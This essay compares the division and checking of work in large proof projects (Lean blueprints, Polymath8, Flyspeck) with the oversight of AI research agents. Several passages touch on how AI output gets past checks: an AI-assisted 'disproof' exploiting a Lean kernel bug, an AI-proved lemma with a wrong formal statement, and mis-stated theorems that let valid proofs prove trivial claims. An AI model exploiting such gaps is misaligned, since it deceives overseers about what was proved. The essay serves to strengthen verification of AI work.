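# Division of labour in large proof projects as a model for overseeing AI research agents

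## What a proof checker checks, and what people still have to check

People often divide the work on a large mathematical proof, with each person handling one part. Some groups have worked in the open, on blogs and wikis. Others have used software that checks every logical step, and in 2026 companies began giving the same kind of work to large teams of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, files and a code repository. All these projects had to combine work that no single member could check in full. People who oversee AI research agents now have the same problem. They must find out whether the agents' work is correct and stays within its instructions, and fix any problems they find.

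There is already more of this work than people can read. arXiv, the server where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and AI tools helped drive the rise, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on submissions per author, but it still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the computer had checked the right statements.

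The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem earns belief only when people read it, criticize it and reuse it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they see the release as pollution, because human attention is finite and large numbers of unexamined proofs use it up. They are right that posting a proof is different from vetting it, but human reading was never a complete safeguard. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that about 6% of 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 had a counterexample serious enough that a central claim needs reworking. People also do several jobs at once when they read a proof. A proof checker takes over one of them, checking individual steps, and does it far better than people do.

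### The kernel and what it rests on

In a formal proof, every step is justified by the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Writing out so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, which is software in which definitions, statements and proofs are written as code that a computer can check. Examples include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Rewriting a mathematical argument as code for a proof assistant is called formalization.

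People rarely write out the lowest-level steps. They write short commands, or tactics, such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify", and each tactic generates a piece of low-level proof. A small program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic and accepts or rejects it. A faulty tactic can waste its user's time, but *The Lean Language Reference*, the official manual, points out that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks their output. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the reasoning of a stranger or an AI model if the kernel accepts their proof.

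A proof can also be incomplete. In Lean the word "sorry" stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet, and the file still compiles, with a warning. This is useful for planning, but it can mislead anyone who looks only at the final theorem, because Lean's editor puts two blue ticks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even if a lemma it relies on still contains a "sorry". A separate command prints every axiom (an assumption taken without proof) on which a theorem depends, directly or through its lemmas. Lean records each "sorry" as an axiom, so the command also reveals unfinished proofs. A complete proof normally needs at most three standard axioms, among them the axiom of choice. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because a person who adds one can use it to prove false statements, and according to Lean's manual the software cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. Rute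 (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, allowed that an axiom might sometimes stand in for a hard earlier result, but wrote that each one "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

The trusted base of a result consists of the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the final statement, all of which must be right before anyone should believe the result. Kernels occasionally fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

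How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may trick the user or the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file containing only the statements, and the untrusted party then supplies the proofs. Comparator builds the proofs in a sandbox and confirms that the statements and every definition behind them match the trusted file exactly and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode it also runs several independently written kernels. This arrangement is strong largely because whoever sets the task is separate from whoever solves it. The manual notes that it still assumes the trusted person made no mistake in the statements.

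### The statement is a separate matter

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about an AI-written proof, and the first is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example there of how the two can differ. His code imports Lean's library and then defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This claim looks right but is false, because the theorem concerns positive whole numbers and Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. The definition still compiles because a false statement can be well formed, but a proof of it would fail.

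That makes this slip fairly harmless, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would get stuck and eventually ask why. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone requires a, b and c to be positive, but writes that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for *some* exponent n ≥ 3 instead of *every* such exponent. This version is true, and a student could prove it. If c is no larger than the bigger of a and b, the left side always exceeds the right. If c is larger than both, cⁿ exceeds the sum once n is big enough. The kernel would accept the proof, and the file would contain a nearly trivial result under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a statement error, which means that the formal statement or one of its definitions differs from what people meant, so a valid proof proves the wrong thing.

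Finding such errors takes a reader who knows both the mathematics and the language. Such a reader can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, Buzzard's post describes a proposed Lean statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because the definitions it needs do not exist yet in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics in Lean. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors in Mathlib. Human experts review what goes into it, so a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions leaves a reader little to inspect. If a statement relies on new definitions written by an agent, someone has to read those too, even when the kernel has checked the proof.

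### Splitting a proof with a blueprint

People still have to decide how to divide the work. Massot (2025) recalls in the talk *Coordinating large formalization projects* that an early landmark, the formal proof of the odd order theorem about finite groups, came from a small core team around Georges Gonthier that coordinated by email and in meetings. After that project, Patrick Massot wrote software for larger and looser groups, and his talk lists 36 projects that use it. The central document is a blueprint, a human-readable plan that breaks a proof into small statements and links each to its formal counterpart. From the blueprint, the software draws a dependency graph that shows which statements rest on which others and colours each by its status.

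An invented project shows how this works. A team wants to formalize the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (3, 7, 11, 19 and so on). The lead splits the proof into four lemmas, in which every remainder is on division by 4:

- Lemma 1: a product of numbers that all leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1.
- Lemma 2: every odd number leaves remainder 1 or 3.
- Lemma 3: every number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. The proof uses Lemmas 1 and 2.
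- Lemma 4: if P is the product of a finite list of primes, no prime on the list divides 4P − 1.

The theorem follows from Lemmas 3 and 4. Given any finite list of primes of the right kind, the number 4P − 1 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so by Lemma 3 it has a prime factor of the right kind. By Lemma 4 that factor is missing from the list, so no finite list is complete.

The graph has five nodes and four arrows. At first only the English text exists. The lead writes all five statements in Lean with "sorry" for each proof, and the nodes' borders turn green (statement formalized) and their backgrounds blue (proof open for work). Ana claims the theorem and Ben claims Lemma 3, and they work at the same time. Ana finishes first. Her proof cites Lemmas 3 and 4, the kernel accepts it, and her node's background turns green. The theorem does not yet have a complete proof, and the command that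 prints axioms would still report a "sorry". Her node turns dark green only when the last lemma is done, because that colour means that the proof and everything it depends on are complete.

Ana's proof uses only the statement of Lemma 3, so she never has to look at Ben's proof of it. Ben can take five lines or five hundred, or hand the job to an AI agent, and her work stands as long as the statement doesn't change. Tao (2023), then leading a formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, called this "decoupling", meaning that people could prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and could formalize a theorem before, after or alongside the lemmas it needs.

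The graph also gives some protection against errors in statements, but less for the final theorem. If the lead wrote Lemma 3 too strongly, as "every number above 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3", Ben would get stuck trying to prove it, because 5 is a counterexample. If the lemma gave only an *odd* prime factor, Ben would succeed, but Ana would get stuck trying to use it. Nothing else in the project uses the final theorem, so if its statement is too weak, every proof can still succeed and every node can turn dark green.

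The project therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the statements. Massot calls it crucial to have someone who divides the project into pieces, states the results and reviews contributions. During his own project, Tao (2023) came to think that writing and maintaining the blueprint was no less important than the formalization and required somewhat different skills. In *Writing the blueprint*, Degenne (2025) tells blueprint writers on a Brownian motion project to extract many small lemmas and to name every earlier lemma that a proof uses, because the person who picks up the task will not have read what came before. Contributors to that project claim tasks on the code-hosting site GitHub. For a later phase of the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao (2024) counted by hand about 46 blue nodes still to fill, then posted a list of tasks in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*, with the names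 of those who had claimed them.

### Keeping the blueprint in step with the code

In Massot's original software, contributors type the arrows and the "done" marks into the blueprint by hand. The software checks that each Lean item named in the plan exists, but it does not check the arrows or the marks. When people revise proofs and forget to update the plan, it no longer matches the proofs. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) takes this information from the code instead. A contributor tags a definition or theorem in the Lean file. The package then traces everything the tagged item uses to find its arrows, looks for "sorry" to find its status, and generates the blueprint entry. When its developers converted five existing projects, they found missing arrows, theorems already in Mathlib that were not marked as such, and, in a project on Carleson's theorem, a lemma that the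 proof did not use.

These are bookkeeping faults, and none led to a false theorem. A more serious fault appeared in a large project on the prime number theorem, which moved to LeanArchitect in January 2026. An AI system had proved a lemma named Erdős 392. Tao noticed in the automatically drawn graph that the proof did not depend on the surrounding lemmas, and the formal statement turned out to be wrong, although it was valid Lean. Arrows typed by hand could easily have hidden the problem, because they record what the planner expects a proof to use.

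Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on a single theorem, a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables. GPT-5 Pro drafted the blueprint, and the AI prover Aristotle filled in the proofs. After one round of revision, all but three nodes had proofs. The failures came from false intermediate statements, because the draft used Lean's ordinary derivative for a function that is differentiable only on an interval, where a different notion applies. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the plan did not reliably fix this, partly because the prover returned little more than a list of unsolved nodes. The graph did narrow the search to a few places, and people then corrected the statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

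People write the English description beside each formal statement, and LeanArchitect does not check whether the two agree. A project can also be too big for one dependency graph, as Massot says of the human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Five questions for any project

Some large proof projects had neither a kernel nor a blueprint, and most research outside mathematics has neither. The same five questions apply to all of them:

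1. Who splits the work? It may be a lead, the volunteers themselves or a coordinating agent.
2. What does each worker have to deliver? A blog comment, a lemma with its proof and a file of code put very different burdens on whoever receives them.
3. Who or what checks it, and does the check cover the statement as well as the proof?
4. How do people record its status, and does the record come from the work itself or from someone's report about it?
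5. Which errors get through, and how did anyone find them?

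## Polymath: open collaboration without a machine checker

In the Polymath projects, volunteers worked out proofs in public blog comments, and other people read them and objected to errors. The projects had no kernel or blueprint. On 26 January 2009, Michael Nielsen, a quantum-computing researcher who was writing a book about online science, posted a talk predicting much larger scientific collaborations over the internet. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed to test the idea and opened the first project, Polymath1, on 27 January.

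Some problems obviously suit a crowd because they split into many subtasks. In a passage of *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* that Nielsen quotes, Gowers asked how best to tackle a problem that does not split up naturally. Polymath1 attempted such a problem. Polymath8, which began four years later, instead divided its work among five groups, and it left a much clearer record of what people had checked.

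### Polymath1: one long conversation

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If a grid of a given side length has enough dimensions, any set that fills at least a given fraction of its cells, say 1%, contains a complete line. Furstenberg and Katznelson had already proved this, but their proof was difficult and used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Gowers wanted an elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to give one. Nobody doubted the theorem, so a mistake could waste people's time but could not lead them to accept a false theorem.

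*But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* (Barany, 2010), a sociological study, reconstructs the project from its blog posts and comments. Gowers began with twelve ground rules and extended them to fifteen after several days of discussion. He wanted short comments with one thought each, even half-formed, and he asked people not to go away and calculate on paper before posting. Participants followed this last rule loosely. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* reprints a remark in which Gowers hoped that the hard thinking would be done by "a sort of super-mathematician" whose brain was spread across many people's brains.

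Early replies came from Jozsef Solymosi of the University of British Columbia, Arizona high school teacher Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009) repeats Gowers and Nielsen's report in *Nature* that more than two dozen people wrote 170,000 words in 800 substantive comments over several weeks. The comments averaged over 200 words, rather longer than Gowers had intended. By late March, Nielsen counted over 1,000 mathematical comments and 23 people who had made notable contributions.

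Comments on the blog appeared in order of time rather than subject, and more than twenty arrived each day. Gowers numbered them so that people could refer back, then split the discussion into threads on his blog and Tao's, with the comment numbers in each thread starting at a new multiple of 100. Nielsen set up a wiki for background material, and it had about 59 pages by late March. Tao began a timeline of significant advances there only in March, when the work was nearly over. Until then, as Barany describes it, people relied mainly on Gowers and Tao, who posted constantly and assessed what others had written, to learn which ideas mattered.

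Gowers declared victory after six weeks. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in the later project, reports that the group had a convincing outline of a proof by then, but that writing it up took closer to six months. In the meantime the argument was scattered over hundreds of comments, a problem raised in Scientific American's *Project Polymath*. Anyone who wanted to check the whole proof had to wait for the paper or piece the argument together themselves.

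### Polymath8: a production line

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. This was the first such bound proved without unproven assumptions. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest number his method could give, and within three weeks other people had reduced the bound to 4,802,222. On 4 June Tao (2013), in *Polymath proposal*, suggested organizing the effort.

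Zhang's argument uses tuples, which are lists of whole numbers such as (0, 2, 6). Adding the same number n to each member gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, and the question is how many of these are prime. For the tuple (0, 2, 4), one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, so all three are prime only once, as 3, 5 and 7. A tuple is admissible if it avoids this problem for every prime p, meaning that its members miss at least one remainder on division by p. Zhang proved that every admissible tuple with k₀ = 3,500,000 members has infinitely many shifts that contain at least two primes, which can't be further apart than the width of the tuple. He then gave an admissible tuple of that size with a width of at most 70,000,000.

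Three numbers therefore control the result. The first, ϖ, measures how evenly primes can be proved to spread over the possible remainders, and Zhang had ϖ = 1/1,168. A sieve, which weights numbers so that those with few prime factors count most, allows a smaller k₀ when ϖ is larger. A smaller k₀ allows a narrower tuple, whose width is the bound H.

Tao's proposal gave each of the three numbers its own sub-project. By the middle of June there were five groups. One worked on the "Type I" and "Type II" estimates that go into ϖ, and another on the harder "Type III" estimates. A third combined these into a statement about how primes are distributed, a fourth turned that statement into a value of k₀, and a fifth searched for narrow tuples with k₀ members. When the first group improved the Type I estimates, the third, fourth and fifth groups in turn updated their results to produce a new value of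 H. This happened daily for several weeks, and Tao compared the process to a factory production line.

| Date (2013) | k₀ | Bound H | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 3 June | 341,640 | 4,802,222 | A less wasteful sieve argument |
| 5 June | 34,429 | 387,974 | The best weights for the sieve |
| 12 June | 22,949 | 249,180 | Tighter error terms and narrower tuples |
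| 23 June | 1,466 | 12,006 | A new sieve by Pintz and stronger estimates for ϖ |
| 27 July | 632 | 4,680 | A better Type I estimate |

Each group needed only a number or an inequality from the group before it, much as Ana in the earlier example needed only the statement of Ben's lemma. Andrew Sutherland of MIT joined even though Zhang's techniques were well outside his main field, because the search for narrow tuples was a self-contained problem that he knew how to work on.

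Some groups' results were much easier to check than others', though. Anyone could test a tuple with a short program, and by the end of June a database automatically recorded the narrowest known tuple for each k₀ up to 5,000. A few lines of code turned a distribution estimate into k₀, but the estimates were long analytic arguments that an expert had to read. Only the tuple group had a mechanical test that made a contributor's reputation irrelevant, much like the one the Equational Theories Project later had for every contribution.

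In October, while participants were proofreading their paper, James Maynard announced a simpler method that gave a bound of 700, quickly revised to 600. It did not need the new distribution estimates, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the project. Maynard then joined a second phase, Polymath8b. Faster code and more powerful computers lowered his bound from 600 to 300, and Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, reports a bound of 252 that February. The project stopped at 246 because lowering it further seemed to need an enormous amount of computation.

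### A public table with question marks

Polymath8 kept its records on a wiki page, *Bounded gaps between primes*. Each row of the main table listed the date, the current values of ϖ, k₀ and H, who obtained each value, and a comment on the method. Participants cared about crediting the right person. When Tao credited Scott Morrison, who hosted the tuple search, with all the improvements to k₀, Morrison asked to change the entries because he had only typed in formulas that Tao had derived.

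A question mark beside a value meant that it was unconfirmed or conditional. Two question marks meant that it was the theoretical limit of an analysis, not a claimed record. When somebody retracted a computation, participants struck out the values that relied on it but left them visible. Bold type marked the best unconditional bound in which the group had high confidence. Other marks showed what a value depended on. For example, a hash sign meant that the bound did not use Deligne's theorems, the deepest outside result the project drew on.

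This is a status record in the sense of the fourth question, and a fairly good one, because it separated "someone has posted this" from "we believe this". It also preserved failures. The 16 June entry describes an attempt to make one step more efficient and adds that "unfortunately, it did not work". But people entered the marks by hand, as they did in Massot's original blueprints, so a mark could be late or wrong. A question mark did not show which step was in doubt, so readers had to check the comments to find out.

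### One error, hour by hour

The comments under Tao's *The prime tuples conjecture* (2013) are timestamped, so readers can trace a single error closely. On the evening of 6 June, Gergely Harcos pointed to a new preprint by János Pintz that improved the constants in Zhang's paper and lowered k₀ to 60,000. The project had already reached 34,429 with a better sieve, so Tao combined that sieve with Pintz's stronger estimates. At 11:35 pm he reported k₀ = 11,018.

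The next group started work at once. Zhi-Wei Sun of Nanjing University posted an admissible tuple that would lower H to 116,386, provided that "Tao's new observation" was correct. Sun's tuple was fine, but his part of the work gave him no way to check whether Tao's figure of 11,018 was correct.

At 2:09 pm on 7 June a commenter known only as v08ltu reported that Pintz had an exponent wrong. The step required dividing one expression by another, which means subtracting exponents, and Pintz had subtracted incorrectly. v08ltu had also made a mistake in the subtraction, and posted again nine minutes later to say that the exponent should be −5a/2, where Pintz had 3a/2. This correction removed much of the preprint's gain over Zhang. A few minutes later v08ltu added that the new figure agreed with a rough calculation from Ben Green's analysis in another thread. The error had come to light during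 an attempt to reconcile the preprint with that analysis.

At 8:57 that evening Tao reported a separate problem. The sieve discards numbers with large prime factors, which introduces an error term called kappa. Pintz's estimate of kappa relied on a step in an older paper by Motohashi and Pintz, and Tao could not reproduce that step. He planned to write to Pintz, and warned that many of the latest records would need a question mark on the wiki. At 11:03 pm v08ltu recomputed everything with an older, clumsier estimate of kappa that the group had already verified, and got k₀ = 26,024.

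Early on 8 June Green wrote that he and v08ltu seemed to have reached the same constraint independently. Tao checked the numbers and at 6:26 am called the value confirmed, about 31 hours after he had posted the wrong one. The two derivations were less independent than they looked. That afternoon v08ltu explained that the correction had taken one ingredient from Pintz on trust, and that Green had apparently rederived it. The wiki listed errata for both papers, and later versions corrected them. Even after the correction, H had fallen from 387,534 to 285,752 in a day.

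The group caught this error quickly because several people were reworking the same few pages to get a stronger result from them. That kind of attention is hard to arrange on purpose. Dividing the work into stages did little to help, since everyone in the later stages took k₀ as given. Sun was right to state the assumption next to his result, because when 11,018 failed, everyone knew that 116,386 failed too.

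### Who did the work

Gowers had hoped for a massive collaboration, and Scientific American objected that Polymath1 had ended up with "just six people", all professionals. Studies of the comments largely support this. *The Polymath Project* (2011), by Cranshaw and Kittur, mapped and ranked 1,228 comments from Polymath1. Tao and Gowers wrote the most, according to a news article reposted by Ekonometrika (2011), though some people who commented only a few times had a large impact. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), a statistical study of the projects as a group, attributes 80% of the work to a "hyper-active elite".

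Activity seems to become more concentrated as problems get harder. Tao also ran "mini-polymaths", in which people solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same format. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared these with the research projects in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*. They found that activity in the research projects was concentrated among substantially fewer people, although dozens had taken part in both.

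Counts like these treat every comment alike, but comments serve different purposes. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, classified the 174 comments of the third mini-polymath by their main activity. A follow-up, *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018), describes how two researchers together read the 147 comments posted before Tao announced a solution and sorted them into five categories of nearly equal size. About 20% of the comments offered examples and another 20% discussed concepts. Much of the record is therefore exploration that never appears in a finished proof.

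Outsiders also find it hard to tell which comments matter. Kloumann and colleagues tested whether algorithms could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The algorithms did significantly better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was clearly harder than telling research comments from olympiad ones. A comment's text was a better guide than other people's reactions to it. This difficulty helps explain the dependence on Gowers and Tao, since somebody had to sort the comments and few people could.

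Participants in Polymath8 mostly accept that the core was small. Tao puts it at "perhaps a dozen or two" active people, with many more following along. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, thought it felt close to a standard collaboration, except that anyone could join at any time. This openness mattered a good deal, because no project leader knew who had what to contribute, and so none could have assigned the following work in advance. Kowalski and three colleagues had a better approach to the Type III estimates, and one of them, Philippe Michel, doubts they would ever have published such a technical improvement without the project. Thomas Engelsma contributed tables of narrow tuples he had computed more than a decade earlier. Pace Nielsen of Brigham Young University, who began by pointing out minor corrections, realized one morning that a construction the group was attempting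 would contradict a known barrier in sieve theory.

Openness also had drawbacks. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false, and they remain on the blog. Maynard and Nielsen, neither of whom had a permanent post, warned junior mathematicians that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit for taking part.

### Projects that stalled

Fifteen more formal Polymath projects had followed the first by 2019, according to ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019). Several began with as much energy as Polymath1 but stalled when the first promising ideas met obstacles and too few people kept paying attention. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without randomness. It published a modest partial result but did not beat the fastest known method. Polymath7, on the "hot spots" conjecture about heat flow in acute triangles, stalled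 altogether.

Others could still build on both efforts because everything was public, whereas a private collaboration that fails usually leaves nothing for others to use. Another mathematician used some of Polymath7's ideas, with permission, in a separate paper. HLF Foundation's *Doing maths on the internet* recounts how Polymath5 contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem.

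Barany attributes the fate of the later projects to whether organizers and contributors kept up a critical level of participation. Sutherland credits Polymath8's success to a famous problem, a single number that showed progress, largely independent sub-problems, and a leader who could see the project as a whole. He thinks these were sufficient in this case but does not claim that every project needs them. The number probably contributed a lot. Several participants called the hunt for smaller values addictive, and most open problems have no similar measure of progress between failure and a complete proof.

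### Checking 163 pages

The first Polymath8 paper, which collected arguments from over a dozen blog posts, came to 163 pages, compared with 53 for Zhang's. The length surprised the participants. Tao's explanation is that the format had divided the research so well that no one had to absorb the whole argument during the project. They also divided up the writing, with different people drafting sections in parallel in a shared folder. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on tuples, admitted that he did not understand every detail, which he found somewhat uncomfortable for a "coauthor".

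The group proofread the sections behind its main bounds at least twice. Kowalski, who had planned only a quick review, read the whole text line by line. He redid every computation and reproduced every numerical constant without copying and pasting. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake and no wrong numbers. The journal's referees then found a few more slips that he had missed.

Kowalski considered the number of problems exceptionally small and gave much of the credit to Tao's "strong guiding hand". He wrote that a paper of similar length without such a leader could face serious questions about its correctness if loosely organized authors wrote the sections independently and did not fully master every part.

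## The Kepler conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment: checking proofs that experts could not vouch for

Kowalski could read the whole Polymath8 paper himself. Years earlier, twelve referees had tried to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture that consisted of about 300 pages of text and tens of thousands of lines of code. Hales, one of the two people who found the proof, writes in the retrospective *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

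The Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998. A Berkeley professor had claimed a proof around 1990, but Hales had published counterexamples to it. The referees found no error in the new proof, but after five years they would say only that they were "99% certain" (Adams, 2016, *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*). The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. Hales had already announced a project to bypass the referees in January 2003. He called it Flyspeck, a word built around the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler".

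In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn, asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems because he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of his proof, even though it was short enough to read. This challenge, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, ended with a complete formal proof in July 2022.

### Four parts of one proof

The proof of the Kepler conjecture assumes that a denser packing exists and derives a contradiction. The written part divides space into cells around the balls' centres, which reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours. If every ball has radius 1, a neighbour that touches the central ball has a weight of 1, and the weight falls steadily to 0 for a neighbour whose centre is 2.52 away. Given some further inequalities, the conjecture follows if these weights never add up to more than 12. A cluster with a higher total would form a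 graph, a network of dots and lines, with a long list of special properties. Hales called such graphs tame. A computer lists every tame graph, and further computation shows that no real arrangement of balls fits any of them.

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the official account of Flyspeck, divide the formal proof accordingly:

| Part | What it proves | Size | Proof assistant | Computing time |
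|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A denser packing would produce a tame graph | About 700 lemmas | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| List of graphs | No tame graph is missing from the list | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Linear programs | No graph on the list fits a real cluster of balls | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Geometric bounds that the other parts use | Nearly 1,000, cut into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |

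A small example shows how the linear programs work. Suppose a cluster could exist only if some length x satisfied both x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. The linear program replaces x² with a new variable y and keeps only the fact that y is at least 4. The conditions are now x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first, so the cluster can't exist. In the real cases, an ordinary solver looked for the weights to use when adding the inequalities, and a second program corrected its rounding errors. HOL Light only did the final addition. Nobody had to trust the solver, because wrong weights would have failed to give a contradiction.

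The nonlinear inequalities took far more computing. HOL Light proved them with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π. For example, to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2, one could put the whole range through the formula. This gives a range of −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't prove the claim because it includes negative numbers. A better method starts from the function's value at the midpoint and bounds how far the function can move from it. This gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves the claim. If the resulting range is still too wide, the program halves the region and tries again on each half.

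HOL Light carries out all this arithmetic as chains of logical steps, so it runs far more slowly than the C++ code in the original proof. But the work split up well, so Alexey Solovyev's verification program could run in about 600 separate sessions on Microsoft's cloud, mostly on 32 processor cores at a time. It finished in under a week. Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) announced the completed proof on 10 August. That October, computers at Radboud University repeated the calculation and got identical results.

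The list of graphs needed a different kind of check, because a set of weights is enough to rule out one case, but nothing that short can show that a list is complete. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow therefore had to prove in Isabelle that the program generating the list could not miss a graph. Their proof was the project's first big success, though it later caused the most trouble.

### Bounties for lemmas

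Hales wrote the book *Dense Sphere Packings* as a blueprint for the text part. He made its chapters as independent as he could and broke long proofs into short lemmas. Each of the roughly 700 lemmas had a cash bounty, and Hales assigned lemmas to anyone who asked. A contributor sent back a file of HOL Light code, and Hales reran it before adding it to the project. Adams describes the conditions as minimal: the file had to prove the statement under the name, both agreed in advance, without adding any axioms. About ten people had work accepted this way.

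The wider project had its main centres in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and the official account has 22 authors. It took about 20 work-years, as Hales had predicted in 2003. Lemma numbers kept changing as people revised the book, so each lemma also carried a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, in both the book and the formal proof. Keeping the two consistent still took considerable effort. Hales recalls that the freedom given to contributors left the project with three libraries for handling lists, which all behaved in subtly different ways, and that "the anarchy was barely controlled".

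Hales also kept changing the proof. Each week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing version would help more, and until shortly before the end he always chose revision. At one point the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way of cutting up space, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. The finished formal proof therefore establishes the Kepler conjecture but, as Hales and colleagues state explicitly, does not show that the 1998 proof was free of errors.

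They corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in a section called the main estimate, which derives the properties that a counterexample would have to have. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) repaired it. Bauer and Nipkow's work also exposed a bug in the original program for listing graphs. The bug was never triggered in the 1998 calculation, but it caused an early draft of the blueprint to omit two graphs. Twelve referees had worked on the proof for years without reporting either fault. But neither fault made the theorem false, so the referees' 99% certainty was a reasonable judgement about the conclusion.

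### The join between Isabelle and HOL Light

The 2009 revision described work in three proof assistants, with Rocq used for the nonlinear inequalities, and aimed to bring everything into one. By 2014 the project used two. The final theorem in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The team had proved both conditions in other sessions and had to connect those proofs to the theorem.

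For the nonlinear inequalities, they built a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session without repeating its proof. It computes a digital fingerprint of the theorem and every definition, type and axiom the theorem depends on. If the fingerprint matches one saved when the other session proved the theorem, HOL Light accepts the theorem. This prevents the easy mistake of using the same word for different things in two sessions.

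No such mechanism connected Isabelle to HOL Light. An automatic translator existed, but nobody had maintained it. The Isabelle proof also runs its search as a compiled program and accepts the result, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. So people translated the *statement* of the graph theorem by hand, along with all of its definitions, and HOL Light took it as an unproved assumption. Anyone who believes the final result has to trust that:

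- the hand translation means the same as the original;
- Isabelle ran its compiled search correctly;
- both systems used the same list of graphs, which they each generated from one master file.

The difference between the two logics is less worrying, because the statement covers only finitely many cases and could in principle be written out as one very long formula in elementary logic.

Hales calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Hales and colleagues add that it needed only rote copying, not mathematical reasoning, which makes an error less likely. But the Isabelle and HOL Light versions differed in places. In Isabelle, a graph counts as planar (drawable without crossing lines) if a particular step-by-step drawing procedure can produce it. The HOL Light text defines planarity by a formula relating the numbers of points, lines and regions. Somebody had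 to prove that these definitions fit together, and the proof is part of an 84-page unpublished appendix. Hales found this work very unpleasant. The drawing procedure came from an old Java program that was not written with proof in mind, and it had been translated three times before he had to reason about it.

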